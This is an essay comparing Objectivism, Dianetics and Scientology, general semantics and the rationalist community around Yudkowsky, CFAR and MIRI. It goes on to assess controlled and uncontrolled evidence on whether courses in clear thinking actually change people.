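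Peikoff argued partly that "Objectivism" was Rand's name for her own ideas, so people who changed them should call the result something else. Rand had said much the same, and this is reasonable as a rule about names, since nobody calls Einstein's theory Newtonian mechanics. But Peikoff also wanted people who rejected a fundamental part of Rand's philosophy to leave the movement. Physicists can reject Newton and remain physicists, because their subject is motion, not Newton.

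He also argued that new knowledge cannot change a philosophy, because other knowledge rests on philosophy. Kelley replied in a short book, *Truth and Toleration in Objectivism*, that this is true only of axioms such as the law of non-contradiction, without which nothing could count as evidence. He argued that Rand's theory of how people form concepts is a claim about the human mind, and that new evidence could require revising it, as happened with Newton's theory of gravity. Kelley also pointed out that Rand's philosophical essays would fit in one volume and that Objectivism still lacked an adequate theory of induction, the reasoning from particular cases to general conclusions.

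Kelley had the stronger argument. If nobody can add to the fundamentals, Objectivism may never have a full account of how people learn from experience, which is a serious gap in a philosophy of reason. In 1990 he founded his own institute, now called the Atlas Society, and invited the Brandens back. Ed Snider, who had helped found Peikoff's institute, also helped with Kelley's.

### Yudkowsky's diagnosis

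In December 2007, more than a year before he founded LessWrong, Yudkowsky published two essays on Overcoming Bias about how such groups go wrong. In *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult*, he argued that loyalty to one's own group and uncritical praise of its leader are ordinary human behaviour, so any group with an unusual goal will drift towards becoming a "cult" unless its members keep working against it. He thought people should ask how far a group had drifted, and in which of its activities, rather than whether it was a cult. He wrote that even science has this problem, and that journals counter it by hiding authors' names from reviewers.

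Six days later he applied the idea to Rand in *Guardians of Ayn Rand*. In his account, admirers praised her, she enjoyed it too much to stop them, and she used the resulting power to crush people who offended her. Her praise of reason did not protect anyone, because followers could produce a "rational" justification for whatever she said. He thought she should have told them, "Study science, not just me!" He recommended probability theory, psychology and history, since no single person can support a whole science.

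Yudkowsky was partly replying to Michael Shermer, whose essay *The Unlikeliest Cult in History* attributed the expulsions to what Objectivists believed. In his account, they thought reason could settle moral questions with certainty, so they concluded that anyone who disagreed had reasoned badly and that anyone who could not be corrected had to leave. Yudkowsky answered that chemists are certain about atoms and have not become a cult.

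Objectivists had a theory that linked error to vice, whereas chemists do not believe that a person who doubts atoms is wicked. General semantics also had a revered founder and an unusual goal, yet Korzybski put up with Hayakawa for years. His doctrine may have helped, because it taught people to distrust the labels they put on one another. Scott, however, expelled about a hundred Technocrats in 1948 without any theory that error was evil. Yudkowsky was probably right that any group can start expelling its critics, and Shermer was probably right that some doctrines make it easier.

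Yudkowsky also used Rand's circle as an example of evaporative cooling, saying that the moderates left in 1968 and the strongest supporters stayed. That may be true of ordinary followers, but Branden was not a moderate, and the expulsions had begun a decade before he left.

Yudkowsky warned his own readers in the essays, and one commenter joked that they should have no fixed ideas "except the Sequences, which are canon". Several high-control groups still formed on the edges of the rationalist community, although Ozy Brennan says in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* that Yudkowsky has shown little interest in running one.

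### The launch of Dianetics

Dianetics had a much faster start than Objectivism. John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding Science Fiction*, believed Hubbard had relieved his chronic sinus trouble and printed a long article by him in the May 1950 issue. The book *Dianetics: The Modern Science of Mental Health* came out the same month and became a bestseller.

Hubbard divided the mind into an "analytical mind", which reasons perfectly if it has correct information, and a "reactive mind", which stores "engrams", complete recordings of what happens around a person during pain or unconsciousness. In one of his examples, a man knocks a woman out, kicks her and calls her a faker while a tap runs in the kitchen and a car passes outside. Years later, the sound of a tap or a car can bring back the pain and the feeling that she is a faker, without her knowing why.

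To remove an engram, a helper called an auditor asked the patient to go through the incident repeatedly until it lost its force. Hubbard said that many engrams dated from before birth. He said that a person who had erased them all, called a "clear", had a perfect memory and no psychosomatic illness. His theory traced human error to a single source, the engram, and he claimed that ordinary people could learn from a book how to remove engrams from one another.

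Outsiders could easily check some of Hubbard's claims. In August 1950 he presented a physics student as a clear to a large audience in Los Angeles. She could not remember a basic formula or, when he turned his back, the colour of his tie. In September the American Psychological Association said that evidence did not support his claims and asked its members to use the techniques only in research to test them. Joseph Winter, the doctor who had written the book's introduction, resigned from Hubbard's foundation in October and later wrote that he had never seen a clear. The few experiments psychologists ran in the 1950s did not support the theory either.

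### From a foundation to a church

The Hubbard Dianetic Research Foundation opened in New Jersey in 1950 and soon had branches in several cities. The science fiction novelist A. E. van Vogt ran the Los Angeles branch. The foundation took in money quickly at first but spent it faster, and by early 1951 the Dianetics craze was fading. New Jersey's medical examiners took the foundation to court for teaching medicine without a licence, and Campbell left that year.

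Don Purcell, a businessman in Wichita, Kansas, paid for a new foundation, but the old foundation's creditors pursued it, and it filed for bankruptcy in February 1952. Purcell bought its assets, including the rights to Dianetics, so Hubbard lost control of Dianetics for a time. Hubbard then began teaching Scientology, which added past lives and an immortal spirit. In an April 1953 letter, he raised "the religion angle" with a colleague and remarked that they could hardly have fewer customers. He incorporated the first Church of Scientology that December.

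The letter suggests that money played a part in the decision, though Hubbard's teaching had already become more spiritual. Van Vogt did not follow him into Scientology and continued to practise Dianetics.

### Was Scientology a spin-off of general semantics?

Some rationalists have described Scientology as a spin-off of general semantics. Hubbard certainly borrowed from Korzybski and listed him among his influences in *Science of Survival* (1951), although he also thanked "fifty thousand years of thinking men". Korzybski's ideas were common among the writers Hubbard knew. Konstantinou's *The Eccentric Polish Count Who Influenced Classic SF's Greatest Writers* names Robert Heinlein as one example. Van Vogt had popularised the ideas with *The World of Null-A*, a novel about a superman trained in non-Aristotelian thinking, which Campbell serialised in 1945. The SF Encyclopedia says that general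 semantics "probably had some influence" on Dianetics.

One borrowing is fairly easy to recognise. Hubbard wrote that the analytical mind "computes in differences" and the reactive mind "in identities". *Dianetics and general semantics*, a comparison by a writer on general semantics, matches this roughly to Korzybski's contrast between a considered response and an automatic one. In both systems, people go wrong when they treat a new situation as if it were an old one. But the systems explain the mistake differently and treat it differently:

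| | General semantics | Dianetics |
|---|---|---|
| Why people make the mistake | Habits they learned with their language | Recordings of painful or unconscious moments |
| What they should do | Pause, and look for differences and omissions | Go through the moment again until it loses its force |
| Who does the work | The student, for life | An auditor and a patient, until the patient is "clear" |

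Hubbard's treatment is closer to one that Josef Breuer and Sigmund Freud described in the 1890s, in which patients relived painful memories to free themselves of symptoms.

Borrowing some ideas from general semantics is not enough to make Scientology its descendant. There is no sign of a closer connection, such as Hubbard training under Korzybski or breaking away from the Institute with some of its members. Korzybski died two months before the *Astounding* article appeared, and his Institute did not sponsor Dianetics. Van Vogt is the strongest link, but he had promoted general semantics mainly through fiction, and Hubbard had already designed Dianetics when van Vogt joined.

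General semanticists did not welcome Dianetics either. In 1951 Hayakawa reviewed Hubbard's book in *ETC.* under the title *From Science-fiction to Fiction-science*. He called Hubbard an "almost unparalleled illustration" of the principle that people absorb their own habits of language. He thought Hubbard had written so many millions of words of fantasy that he had come to believe in that sort of thing. Hubbard took some ideas and readers from general semantics but built a separate movement.

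### Correcting the author

Scientologists have even less freedom to revise their founder's work than Peikoff allowed Objectivists. In a 1965 policy letter, Hubbard wrote that fewer than twenty of the suggestions he had received had lasting value and none was basic. He told members to apply his methods exactly. Anyone who attacked or altered them could be labeled a "suppressive person", and other members, including relatives, had to cut off contact with that person.

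Objectivists also shunned people, but the consequences were usually milder. Rothbard, Branden and Kelley all kept writing and teaching, and Kelley could start a rival institute because nobody needs permission to discuss a philosophy. The Church of Scientology has used its copyrights and trademarks against people who practise Hubbard's methods independently. The Church is much closer to a high-control group than the Objectivist movement has been since Rand's death.

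Rand published her arguments, so outsiders can examine them. Her private papers were harder to see. *In the Ayn Rand Archive*, by the historian Jennifer Burns (2017), describes nearly eight years of work in a "carefully guarded and privately held" collection. But criticism had little effect on orthodox Objectivists. Peikoff held that anyone who fully grasped and accepted Rand's concept of objectivity would accept her philosophy, so he could always explain a critic's objections as a failure to grasp it. Hubbard's early claims were more scientific in one respect, because they included perfect memory, which is easy to test. After those claims failed, he moved on to past lives, which are much harder to check.

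The Church of Scientology won tax exemption in the United States in 1993 and still sells courses based on Hubbard's texts, but psychologists have not adopted his theory. Rand's followers never built an organisation of that size, but she had more influence on politics than Hubbard did. Greenspan ran the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, from 1987 to 2006. The Republican congressman Paul Ryan told the Atlas Society in 2005 that he made his staff read Rand, according to the Rotman Institute of Philosophy, though he later distanced himself from her. Ryan is a Catholic and Rand was an atheist, so he could not have been an Objectivist by Peikoff's definition. Part of her influence came through readers like him, who accepted only some of her ideas.

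## The rationalist community: origins, teachings and organisations

Eliezer Yudkowsky kept the parts of general semantics he liked. He seems to have encountered it in one textbook and two works of science fiction, and there is no sign that he ever took a course in it. Much of what he later taught came from other sources.

### How general semantics reached Yudkowsky

Most of the evidence comes from Eric Raymond, who asked Yudkowsky about his reading by email. Raymond's *Rationalism before the Sequences* ends with a list of 26 works, in which he marked the 18 that Yudkowsky said he had read. Three of those draw on general semantics: Hayakawa's *Language in Thought and Action*, van Vogt's *The World of Null-A* and "Gulf", a 1949 story by Robert Heinlein. The hero of "Gulf" is a spy who joins a secret group with an invented language for fast, precise thought. The group expects its members to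 reason clearly even when hungry, tired or in combat. Yudkowsky acknowledged the story's influence but said *Null-A* had excited him more.

Korzybski's *Science and Sanity* has no mark. In a LessWrong discussion of Raymond's *Me and Less Wrong*, one user recalled Yudkowsky saying that he had given up on Korzybski but read Hayakawa. Korzybski distrusted Hayakawa's simplified version of general semantics.

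Some of the borrowing is easy to see. In "Twelve Virtues of Rationality", an early essay, Yudkowsky wrote of "carrying your map through to reflecting the territory", and Raymond recognised the source. When describing his past mistakes, Yudkowsky sometimes added the year to his name as a subscript, which looks like Korzybski's device of dating.

General semantics has influenced CFAR much less. Someone asked CFAR's staff whether they had studied the failure of general semantics, since both groups tried to train people's immediate reactions. A staff member replied that its influence on CFAR was mostly indirect and that he could think of only one colleague, Davis Kingsley, who had read much about it. On LessWrong, an admirer of Korzybski complained that people there repeated his line about the map but showed little other sign of his influence.

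Yudkowsky therefore inherited the image of the map, some habits of language and perhaps the ambition to make a teachable system. But Raymond had the same ambition, and he believes dozens or hundreds of other people were looking for clearer thinking in much the same books. CFAR, like the Institute of General Semantics, came to depend on short residential courses and donations. Nobody seems to have copied the Institute, so this likeness is better evidence of what such projects tend to become than the shared image of the map.

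### Why he wrote the Sequences

According to *Rationalists* (2026), Futures Garden's critical introduction to the movement, Yudkowsky started SL4 in 2001 as a mailing list about machines far more intelligent than people. As a teenager he had wanted to build such a machine as soon as possible, because he assumed that anything intelligent enough would work out what was right and do it. He later decided that this was a disastrous mistake. Being clever had not stopped him from getting the most important question wrong, so he could not count on intelligence to protect other researchers from the same error.

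He then found it hard to explain the danger. His argument had many steps, and listeners rejected the last ones because they had never accepted the first. He called the gap between what listeners already accepted and what he was arguing "inferential distance". For example, he thought readers had to understand how evolution can produce intricate designs without a goal, and why people wrongly expect other minds to resemble their own, before they could see how a machine could be very capable and have goals that no human would choose. He wrote the Sequences to supply the missing steps, and at his busiest he published about one essay a day.

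This purpose makes the essays harder to judge as a course in reasoning. A reader who finishes several hundred of them and agrees with Yudkowsky about AI may have learned to think better, or may have absorbed his assumptions. Readers could still disagree, though. Robin Hanson, his co-author on Overcoming Bias, argued with him at length in 2008 about how suddenly AI would improve, and was not persuaded. John Salvatier, who works with CFAR, has since said that neither man was really trying to understand the other and each used the debate to sharpen his own view.

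### What the Sequences teach

Yudkowsky began with beliefs that make no difference to what anyone expects. In one example, two people argue about whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. One says yes, meaning vibrations in the air, and the other says no, meaning that nobody hears anything. Both would expect a recorder left in the forest to pick up the crash, so they disagree only about the word "sound", as Korzybski would also have said. Yudkowsky also asked readers to treat every belief as a prediction, and to be suspicious of any belief that would fit whatever happened. The philosopher Charles Peirce had made a similar proposal in 1878, but Yudkowsky told Raymond that he had never read Peirce's paper and knew such ideas from secondary sources.

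He also taught that people should hold beliefs to a degree, as probabilities, and change them by a definite amount when evidence arrives. The amount comes from Bayes' rule, named after an eighteenth-century clergyman. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E, the rule is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

where P(H | E) means the probability of H once E is known.

Yudkowsky's introduction to the rule, written before the Sequences, opens with a medical problem. One per cent of women who attend a routine screening have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80 per cent of women who have cancer and for 9.6 per cent of women who do not. Asked how likely it is that a woman with a positive result has cancer, many doctors have answered 70 to 80 per cent.

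Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of them test positive. Of the other 990, about 95 also test positive. So 103 women have positive results and only 8 of them have cancer:

8 ÷ 103 ≈ 7.8 per cent

The result raises the probability almost eightfold, but the starting probability is so low that cancer is still unlikely. If the woman has a second positive test, and its errors are independent of the first test's, the probability rises to about 41 per cent. A negative first test would have lowered it from 1 per cent to about 0.2 per cent.

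Yudkowsky concluded from this that if one result would make a person more confident in a belief, the opposite result must make them less confident. The Technocrats broke this rule when they counted the war as evidence for their forecast, whatever it did to the price system.

### What was new after Korzybski

Korzybski had also told people to think in degrees of probability, but he gave them no way to calculate how much a fact should change their estimates. People therefore could not use his devices to answer the smoker with the long-lived grandfather. Bayes' rule lets them calculate how strong the grandfather is as evidence. Suppose that 15 per cent of lifelong smokers get lung cancer, and that only 1 per cent would if smoking were harmless. The chance that a lifelong smoker escapes the disease is then 85 per cent if smoking causes cancer and 99 per cent if it is harmless. Someone who was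 90 per cent sure that smoking causes cancer should still be about 89 per cent sure after hearing about the grandfather.

The other main addition was experimental psychology. Korzybski inferred people's errors from the structure of their language, while Yudkowsky could cite decades of experiments, many in the tradition of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In one he cited, students gave dates by which they were 50, 75 and 99 per cent sure of finishing a project. Only 13 per cent finished by the first date, 19 per cent by the second and 45 per cent by the third. The usual advice is to base the estimate on how long similar projects took and ignore the details of one's own plan.

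A commenter under *Me and Less Wrong* who had read *Science and Sanity* twice thought the Sequences were the best modern substitute for it. But he criticised Yudkowsky for giving far fewer references than Korzybski, and expected much of the Sequences' neuroscience to become as outdated as Korzybski's. He also thought LessWrong's users relied too much on Bayes' rule, which can rank the explanations someone has already thought of but can't supply a better one when they all fit badly.

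The rule also needs a starting probability. In the screening example, a person who began at 50 per cent would reach 89 per cent after one positive test, while a person who began at 1 per cent would reach 7.8 per cent. Screening records can show which starting probability was right. No such records exist for machines more intelligent than people, so two readers of the Sequences can apply the rule correctly and still disagree about AI.

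### A canon with revisions

In *Rat Traps*, the writer Sheon Han described his pleasure at discovering the Sequences in 2015. He liked their mixture of science and the humanities, and thought Yudkowsky had got about as far as a self-taught person could. When he reread them in 2024, he was much less impressed and blamed their condescension on Yudkowsky's being self-taught. He also complained that rationalist bloggers had come to cite mainly one another, the Sequences and a few approved books. Some LessWrong readers share this worry. One valued Raymond's reading list because the site has so few links to books, especially old ones.

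The rationalists have treated their founder's text more freely than Peikoff treated Rand's. When MIRI published the Sequences as a book in 2015, Yudkowsky listed his mistakes in the preface, and editors have since produced a version about half as long. Han also credits rationalists with a love of self-criticism. But the revisions have mostly been cuts, and some readers have asked why, after more than ten years, nobody has written a proper second version that includes what people have learned since.

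### LessWrong's slump and recovery

Yudkowsky started LessWrong in 2009 with his essays from Overcoming Bias as its first content. It grew quickly and then lost its main writers. According to the EA Forum, around 2013 Yudkowsky began spending most of his time on fan fiction, and the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, another popular contributor, launched his own blog, Slate Star Codex. By 2015 LessWrong had only a fraction of its former activity.

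The community shrank much less than the site, because its writers and readers had moved to other blogs. *2022 Survey Results* lists 166 responses to the site's unofficial census in 2009, 1,636 in 2013 and 3,083 in 2016, the highest figure for any year, when LessWrong was nearly deserted. The count fell to about 300 in 2017 and 61 in 2020, although the site had recovered by then. The number of responses probably depends more on who advertises the survey than on how many rationalists there are.

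A full-time team relaunched LessWrong in late 2017 with new software. In 2021 the team took the name Lightcone Infrastructure and broadened its work. CFAR was its legal parent until the team set up its own nonprofit. General semantics had suffered because two bodies competed for the same supporters. The rationalists' organisations, by contrast, were almost too closely tied. MIRI published the community's main text, CFAR recruited for MIRI, and LessWrong's staff worked for CFAR.

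Lightcone also runs Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley, California. In 2025 the campus cost about $3.6 million and earned about $3.2 million, and Lightcone's other work that year used another $1.7 million of donations. LessWrong had its busiest year, with 4.2 million users, but Lightcone warned that it would close if it raised less than $1.4 million for 2026. By June 2026 one donation page, *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, had reached $1,457,155. In November Lightcone was running Lightcone Commons, a new service that helps donors choose grants and share their cost, and had settled the service's first round.

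### CFAR's turn towards AI and back

CFAR ran about 60 workshops between 2012 and early 2020, each four and a half days long. CFAR counts 1,317 workshop alumni. In *What's going on at CFAR?*, its co-founder Anna Salamon (2025) gives a figure of about 1,900, which includes guests at longer programmes. About 25 people attend a typical workshop, where they learn techniques in small classes and then try them on their own problems. In "double crux", for instance, two people who disagree look for a claim that would change both their minds if it turned out to be false. In a "trigger-action plan", a person ties a new habit to a specific cue, such as taking the stairs whenever they see the lift.

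In July 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grantmaker, awarded CFAR $1,035,000 over two years, according to *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. That December Salamon announced on LessWrong that CFAR would focus on AI safety. This was a smaller change than it looked, since she had joined the AI risk field in 2008, when she thought perhaps twenty people worked on it, and had helped build CFAR at Yudkowsky's suggestion. Most of CFAR's donations from 2012 to 2020 also came from people worried about AI, who gave because it found recruits for MIRI or because they hoped it would help in other ways. Many guests came through effective altruism and paid $3,900 each.

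Salamon now thinks this purpose damaged the teaching. She was constantly frightened about AI, and at workshops she paid most attention to likely donors and to guests with mathematical or programming talent who thought "in MIRI-ish ways". People with unfamiliar skills interested her less, and she believes the alumni community became narrower as a result. Staff often worked more than 60 hours a week. When critics proposed changes, she sometimes withheld information about CFAR's plans so that people could not object to them.

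She wrote this while asking for donations, so she had a reason to make the new CFAR look different from the old one. But the admissions are embarrassing to her, and they describe a concrete case of insularity. The old CFAR was supposed to teach people to welcome criticism, but it was hiding from criticism itself, partly because she feared that even a few public critics would destroy the staff's morale.

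CFAR stopped running workshops in 2020 and spent about five years in what *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025) calls "hibernation". When it returned, it changed its name from "the" to "a" Center for Applied Rationality to show that it no longer claimed to be the only one. It held workshops in November 2025 and January 2026, and *Upcoming CFAR Workshop*, by Davis_Kingsley and pregreene, announced another for the end of September 2026. About two-thirds of the material is old. The instructors work part-time so that they can consider closing CFAR without losing their whole livelihood. Salamon says CFAR's work no longer aims at AI safety, and she does not know whether the organisation can support itself. Duncan Sabien, who wrote CFAR's handbook, objected strongly to the restart, though most of the people Salamon heard from welcomed it.

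### MIRI gives up on research

MIRI (2025) told its donors that from 2000 until about 2022 it had worked mainly on technical research into how to build machines more intelligent than people without causing a catastrophe. Its leaders came to believe that this research would not succeed in time. They now try to persuade governments and the public to stop the development of such machines, though MIRI still pays for a little technical research. In 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached seventh place on the New York Times nonfiction list.

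MIRI spent about $7.1 million in 2025, far more than the new CFAR. That December it held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. Donors gave just over $1.8 million, enough to secure all the available matching money. MIRI expected to start 2026 with $10 million in reserves before those gifts and to spend about $8 million a year, so it had enough money for well over a year. By mid-2026, according to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), it was calling for a global halt and had started a news channel called AI StopWatch. In the autumn it was publishing memos for policymakers on subjects such as China's statements about AI.

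Teaching people to reason and warning them about AI, the two parts of Yudkowsky's project, have therefore become separate efforts. He wrote the Sequences because he thought people needed to reason better before they could understand the danger of AI. MIRI now takes its warning directly to politicians and the public, most of whom will never read the Sequences, while CFAR teaches reasoning without a plan for AI.

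### Who takes part

LessWrong's users are mostly young adults. Among the 552 people who gave their age in a census from the early 2020s, the median was 29 and 86 per cent were under 40. About two-thirds of all respondents said they had never taken the survey before, so either the membership had changed considerably or earlier surveys had missed most members.

Much larger samples come from Astral Codex Ten (ACX), Scott Alexander's current blog. *ACX Survey Results 2025* reports 5,975 participants. Many ACX readers would not call themselves rationalists, but the groups overlap. In LessWrong's 2022 survey, 48 per cent of those who answered a question about that year's ACX survey said they had taken it.

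Han reports that in the 2024 ACX survey about 35 per cent of respondents called themselves liberal, 30 per cent social democratic and only 20 per cent libertarian, despite rationalists' reputation for being libertarian. These labels describe opinions rather than votes, and the respondents were self-selected. Still, the results suggest that most of the movement's readers do not share the politics of its best-known libertarians.

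Comparisons with the general public also need care. In *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey*, the organiser of the LessWrong census was surprised that ACX readers seemed less worried about AI than other Americans. But the national survey had asked whether AI would take over many jobs, while the ACX survey had asked about threats to human existence.

Outsiders can check at least some of what rationalists say about themselves, because Alexander published the survey answers of about 5,500 people for anyone to download. Technocracy Inc., by contrast, kept even its size secret.

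## Evidence on whether training in clear thinking works

All of these movements promised that their training would change people, but few tested it properly. Most offered testimonials or counts of people who had improved. Such counts are weak evidence because people often sign up for a course when something is going badly, and they might have recovered without it. A better test compares graduates with similar people who did not take the course, preferably with random assignment, and measures something other than the graduates' opinions of themselves.

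### What changed in Akron

The clearest figures for any of the older movements come from an opinion survey that the sociologist A. W. Jones ran in Akron, Ohio, in 1938 and 1939. *Property versus Liberty* (Lane, 1942), a review of Jones's book, reports that his interviewers told 1,705 residents seven true stories about conflicts between personal rights and corporate property. Jones used the answers to give each resident a score from 0 to 32, with high scores for those who sympathised with the corporations.

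Jones deliberately included two groups of Technocrats. Those just starting the Study Course averaged 11.9, close to the average for a random sample of the city, while those who had finished it averaged 2.9. Jones concluded that "indoctrination" had turned the second group into a type he found nowhere else, and Adair took the figures as a sign of how efficiently the course changed members' views.

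The course may well have had this effect, but the survey doesn't prove it, because the beginners and the graduates were different people. Suppose ten people enrol, and two score 3 while eight score 14, for an average of 11.8. If the eight dislike what they hear and drop out, the graduates will average 3, although nobody has changed their mind. To rule this out, Jones would have needed to question the same people before and after the course and keep track of those who left.

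Even if the change was real, the scale measured only opinion. It had no correct answers, so a low score could come from careful thought or from 20 weeks of hearing one side. A test of reasoning would have given the graduates a problem that the course had not already answered. For example, Jones could have shown them the Technocrats' own steel figures and asked whether the mills used more labour in 1929 than in 1900. The Sequences would need the same kind of test, because they also teach conclusions along with methods.

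### General semantics in classrooms and hospitals

Teachers of general semantics at least tried to measure thinking. In the 1930s Joseph Trainor, who taught at a college in Ellensburg, Washington, reported that students' intelligence-test scores rose after training in general semantics. But people usually do better the second time they take such a test because they know what to expect. A rise is therefore weak evidence that the training worked unless it is larger than the rise in a similar class that took both tests without the training.

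In the 1950s William Haney devised a test much closer to what the courses taught. Students read a short story in which a businessman has just turned off the lights in a store when a man appears and demands money. The owner opens a cash register, someone scoops up the contents, and the man speeds away. The students then mark statements about the story as true, false or unknown. Many people mark as true the statement that a robber took the money, but they can't tell from the story whether there was a robbery, or whether the businessman was the owner.

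Students who have spent a term learning to separate reports from inferences ought to do well on a classroom exercise about finding hidden assumptions. Their scores do not show whether they will also notice such assumptions in a quarrel at home, where nobody has warned them to look. Korzybski cared mostly about situations like that.

Korzybski's boldest claims rested on reports by Douglas Kelley, an army psychiatrist who had treated some 7,000 soldiers for combat exhaustion without a comparison group. Army psychiatrists got many such soldiers back to some kind of duty with a few days of sleep, food and reassurance close to the front. If most of Kelley's patients would have improved anyway, he would have seen thousands of recoveries whether or not Korzybski's methods helped.

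### Two controlled studies with disappointing results

Dianetics shows how much a comparison group can matter. In 1951 Hubbard's foundation reported that a group of 88 people scored better on tests of intelligence and personality after Dianetic processing. Two years later Harvey Fischer, a doctoral student at New York University, ran a controlled study and found that the therapy had no systematic effect, good or bad, on tests of intelligence, mathematics or personality.

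Fischer's subjects had not become "clear", but he looked for the kind of gains that the foundation had also claimed for people who were not clear. At the end of the 1950s, Jack Fox and two colleagues tested the theory behind the treatment. They drugged a volunteer unconscious, read him a passage from a physics textbook while causing him pain, and had auditors try to recover the words. By Hubbard's account, the volunteer's mind had recorded them completely, but the auditors failed to recover them. The test had only one volunteer, though Hubbard had said that everyone's mind made such recordings.

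A later study, *Psychological Effects of Participation in a Large Group Awareness Training* (Jeffrey Fisher and colleagues, 1989), is more relevant to CFAR because it concerned a short, intensive course for people who wanted to improve their lives. The course was the Forum, a commercial seminar that Werner Erhard started in the 1980s to replace est, his better-known course. The study compared participants with people they had nominated as similar to themselves. Both groups answered questions some weeks before the course, some weeks after it, and about a year and a half later.

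In the first weeks, participants felt more in control of their lives than the comparison group did, but this difference had disappeared by the last survey. The researchers found no other short-term effect. They had not assigned people to the groups at random, so the groups may have differed in ways they missed. Still, the result went against the interests of Erhard's company, which had commissioned the research.

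The team also found that people who signed up for the Forum were more distressed than their peers and had suffered more from recent bad events. Many of them could therefore expect to feel better a year later even without the seminar, and anyone who surveyed only the participants might have credited the Forum with the improvement.

### CFAR's follow-up

CFAR surveyed only its participants. Keys (2015), in *2015 Longitudinal Study*, reported on people who attended its workshops between February 2014 and April 2015. Of the 196 who filled in a survey shortly before their workshop, 135 filled in another about a year later. Keys, who worked for CFAR, listed the measures that did not change as well as those that did:

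| Measure | Change, in standard deviations | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| Score on a reasoning puzzle | 0.19 | No |
| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Useful conversations about oneself | 0.02 | No |
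| Hours worked | −0.10 | No |

A change of 0.36 would move an average participant to about the 64th percentile of the group. Thirteen of the 24 measures in the full list improved significantly. Chance alone would produce about one such improvement, so it is a poor explanation for the results.

The workshop's effect on reasoning is much less clear. Keys tried to measure four errors of judgement. Because he worried that participants would remember the questions, he gave each question to half of them before the workshop and to the other half afterwards. This made the groups so small that he could not detect three of the errors even before the workshop, so he could not show that the workshop reduced them.

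The fourth measure was a puzzle in which Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at unmarried George, and if she isn't, married Jack is looking at her. Most people answer that they cannot tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married.

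Before the workshop, 34 per cent answered correctly, compared with 43 per cent afterwards. With about 60 people in each group, the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 26. Keys would have needed roughly 450 people in each group to detect a 9-point rise reliably. CFAR's largest study provides almost no evidence on whether participants reasoned better.

The improvements in the table are self-reported, which Keys recognized as a problem. One of the largest was in planning for obstacles, which the workshop teaches people to value. Graduates may plan more, or they may have learned that a good rationalist should say so. Participants also reported finding a helpful new technique every 59 days instead of every 98, but they judged for themselves what had helped. Income is harder to overestimate, and it didn't change. However, a year is a short time to expect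 an increase, and many participants were students.

Keys accounted well for the 61 people who never returned the second survey. If none of them had changed, the real effects would be 69 per cent as large as the reported ones. He thought this estimate was too pessimistic, because at the last two workshops he followed up with people until 42 of 48 had replied, and the average effect was the same as in the whole sample.

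Keys had a weaker answer to the possibility that people would have improved anyway. He noted that happiness does not usually rise during people's twenties, and that conscientiousness rises by only about 0.03 standard deviations a year. People who waited longer before the second survey had not gained more, which counts against steady growth. But it doesn't rule out a quick recovery from a bad patch, which could have ended before the earliest replies came in, about six months after the first survey. Keys asked five CFAR staff whether participants arrived at a low point. On average, they thought participants arrived slightly above their usual level, but they stressed that they were guessing. The Forum's researchers had asked the participants and their peers, and found the opposite for their course.

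Participants became more satisfied with their romantic lives on average, mainly because the share in a relationship rose from 58 to 67 per cent. Single people were about as dissatisfied as before, and people in relationships were about as satisfied. The workshop may have helped some participants find partners, but many single people in their mid-twenties find one within a year without attending a workshop.

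CFAR ran a randomised trial in 2012, admitting 15 applicants by lot and keeping 17 others as a comparison group. A year later it found gains in emotional stability and in people's confidence that they could solve their problems, but no visible rise in income, happiness or exercise. A trial this small can reliably detect only effects of about one standard deviation or more, and the largest effect in the later study was less than half that. CFAR had also asked about many outcomes, so one or two positive results could easily have arisen by chance. Its staff did not publish the full results at first because they thought them uninformative, but later called that decision a mistake.

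Keys wrote that a larger trial would have been expensive, since CFAR would have had to find people who wanted to come and then keep them away for a year. To detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, the trial would have needed about 400 people in each group. At 25 guests a workshop, one group would have filled 16 workshops while the other 400 people stayed on a waiting list. CFAR ran about 60 workshops before 2020, so it could have run the trial over several years, but it would have had to turn away many paying guests.

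The 2015 study is still the main evidence people cite. One attendee, in *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop*, compared the study's effect sizes with the figure of about 0.3 for antidepressants and called the results impressive. But the antidepressant figure includes only improvement beyond what patients show on a placebo, whereas CFAR's figures include the whole change from one year to the next. After a reader objected, the attendee agreed that it would be wrong to credit the workshop with all of that change if similar people improved without attending.

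There is less evidence on the revised course. CFAR's *november 2025 workshop pilot program* (2025) reports the organisers' impression that the group's first mainline workshop since 2022 went "quite well".

### Skills that do improve

Psychologists outside these movements have had more success, mostly by teaching less and measuring the results better. The best example is the Good Judgment Project, which Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran at the University of Pennsylvania. From 2011 to 2015 it competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a leader losing office by a certain date, and the researchers randomly assigned some of them to take a short training course.

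The course covered several things that the Sequences also teach. It taught people to start with how often similar events had happened before, to average different estimates, and to watch for common biases. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) found that the course improved accuracy by 6 to 11 per cent in each of the four years, although it took less than an hour.

They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which squares the distance between a forecast and what happened. In its simplest form, a forecaster who gives probability p to an event that then happens scores

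(1 − p)²

and lower scores are better. Someone who says 60 per cent scores 0.16. A 10 per cent improvement brings the score down to 0.144, which is what a forecast of about 62 per cent would have earned. For one forecast this is a small gain. For an intelligence agency that makes thousands of them, it is a good return on an hour's work.

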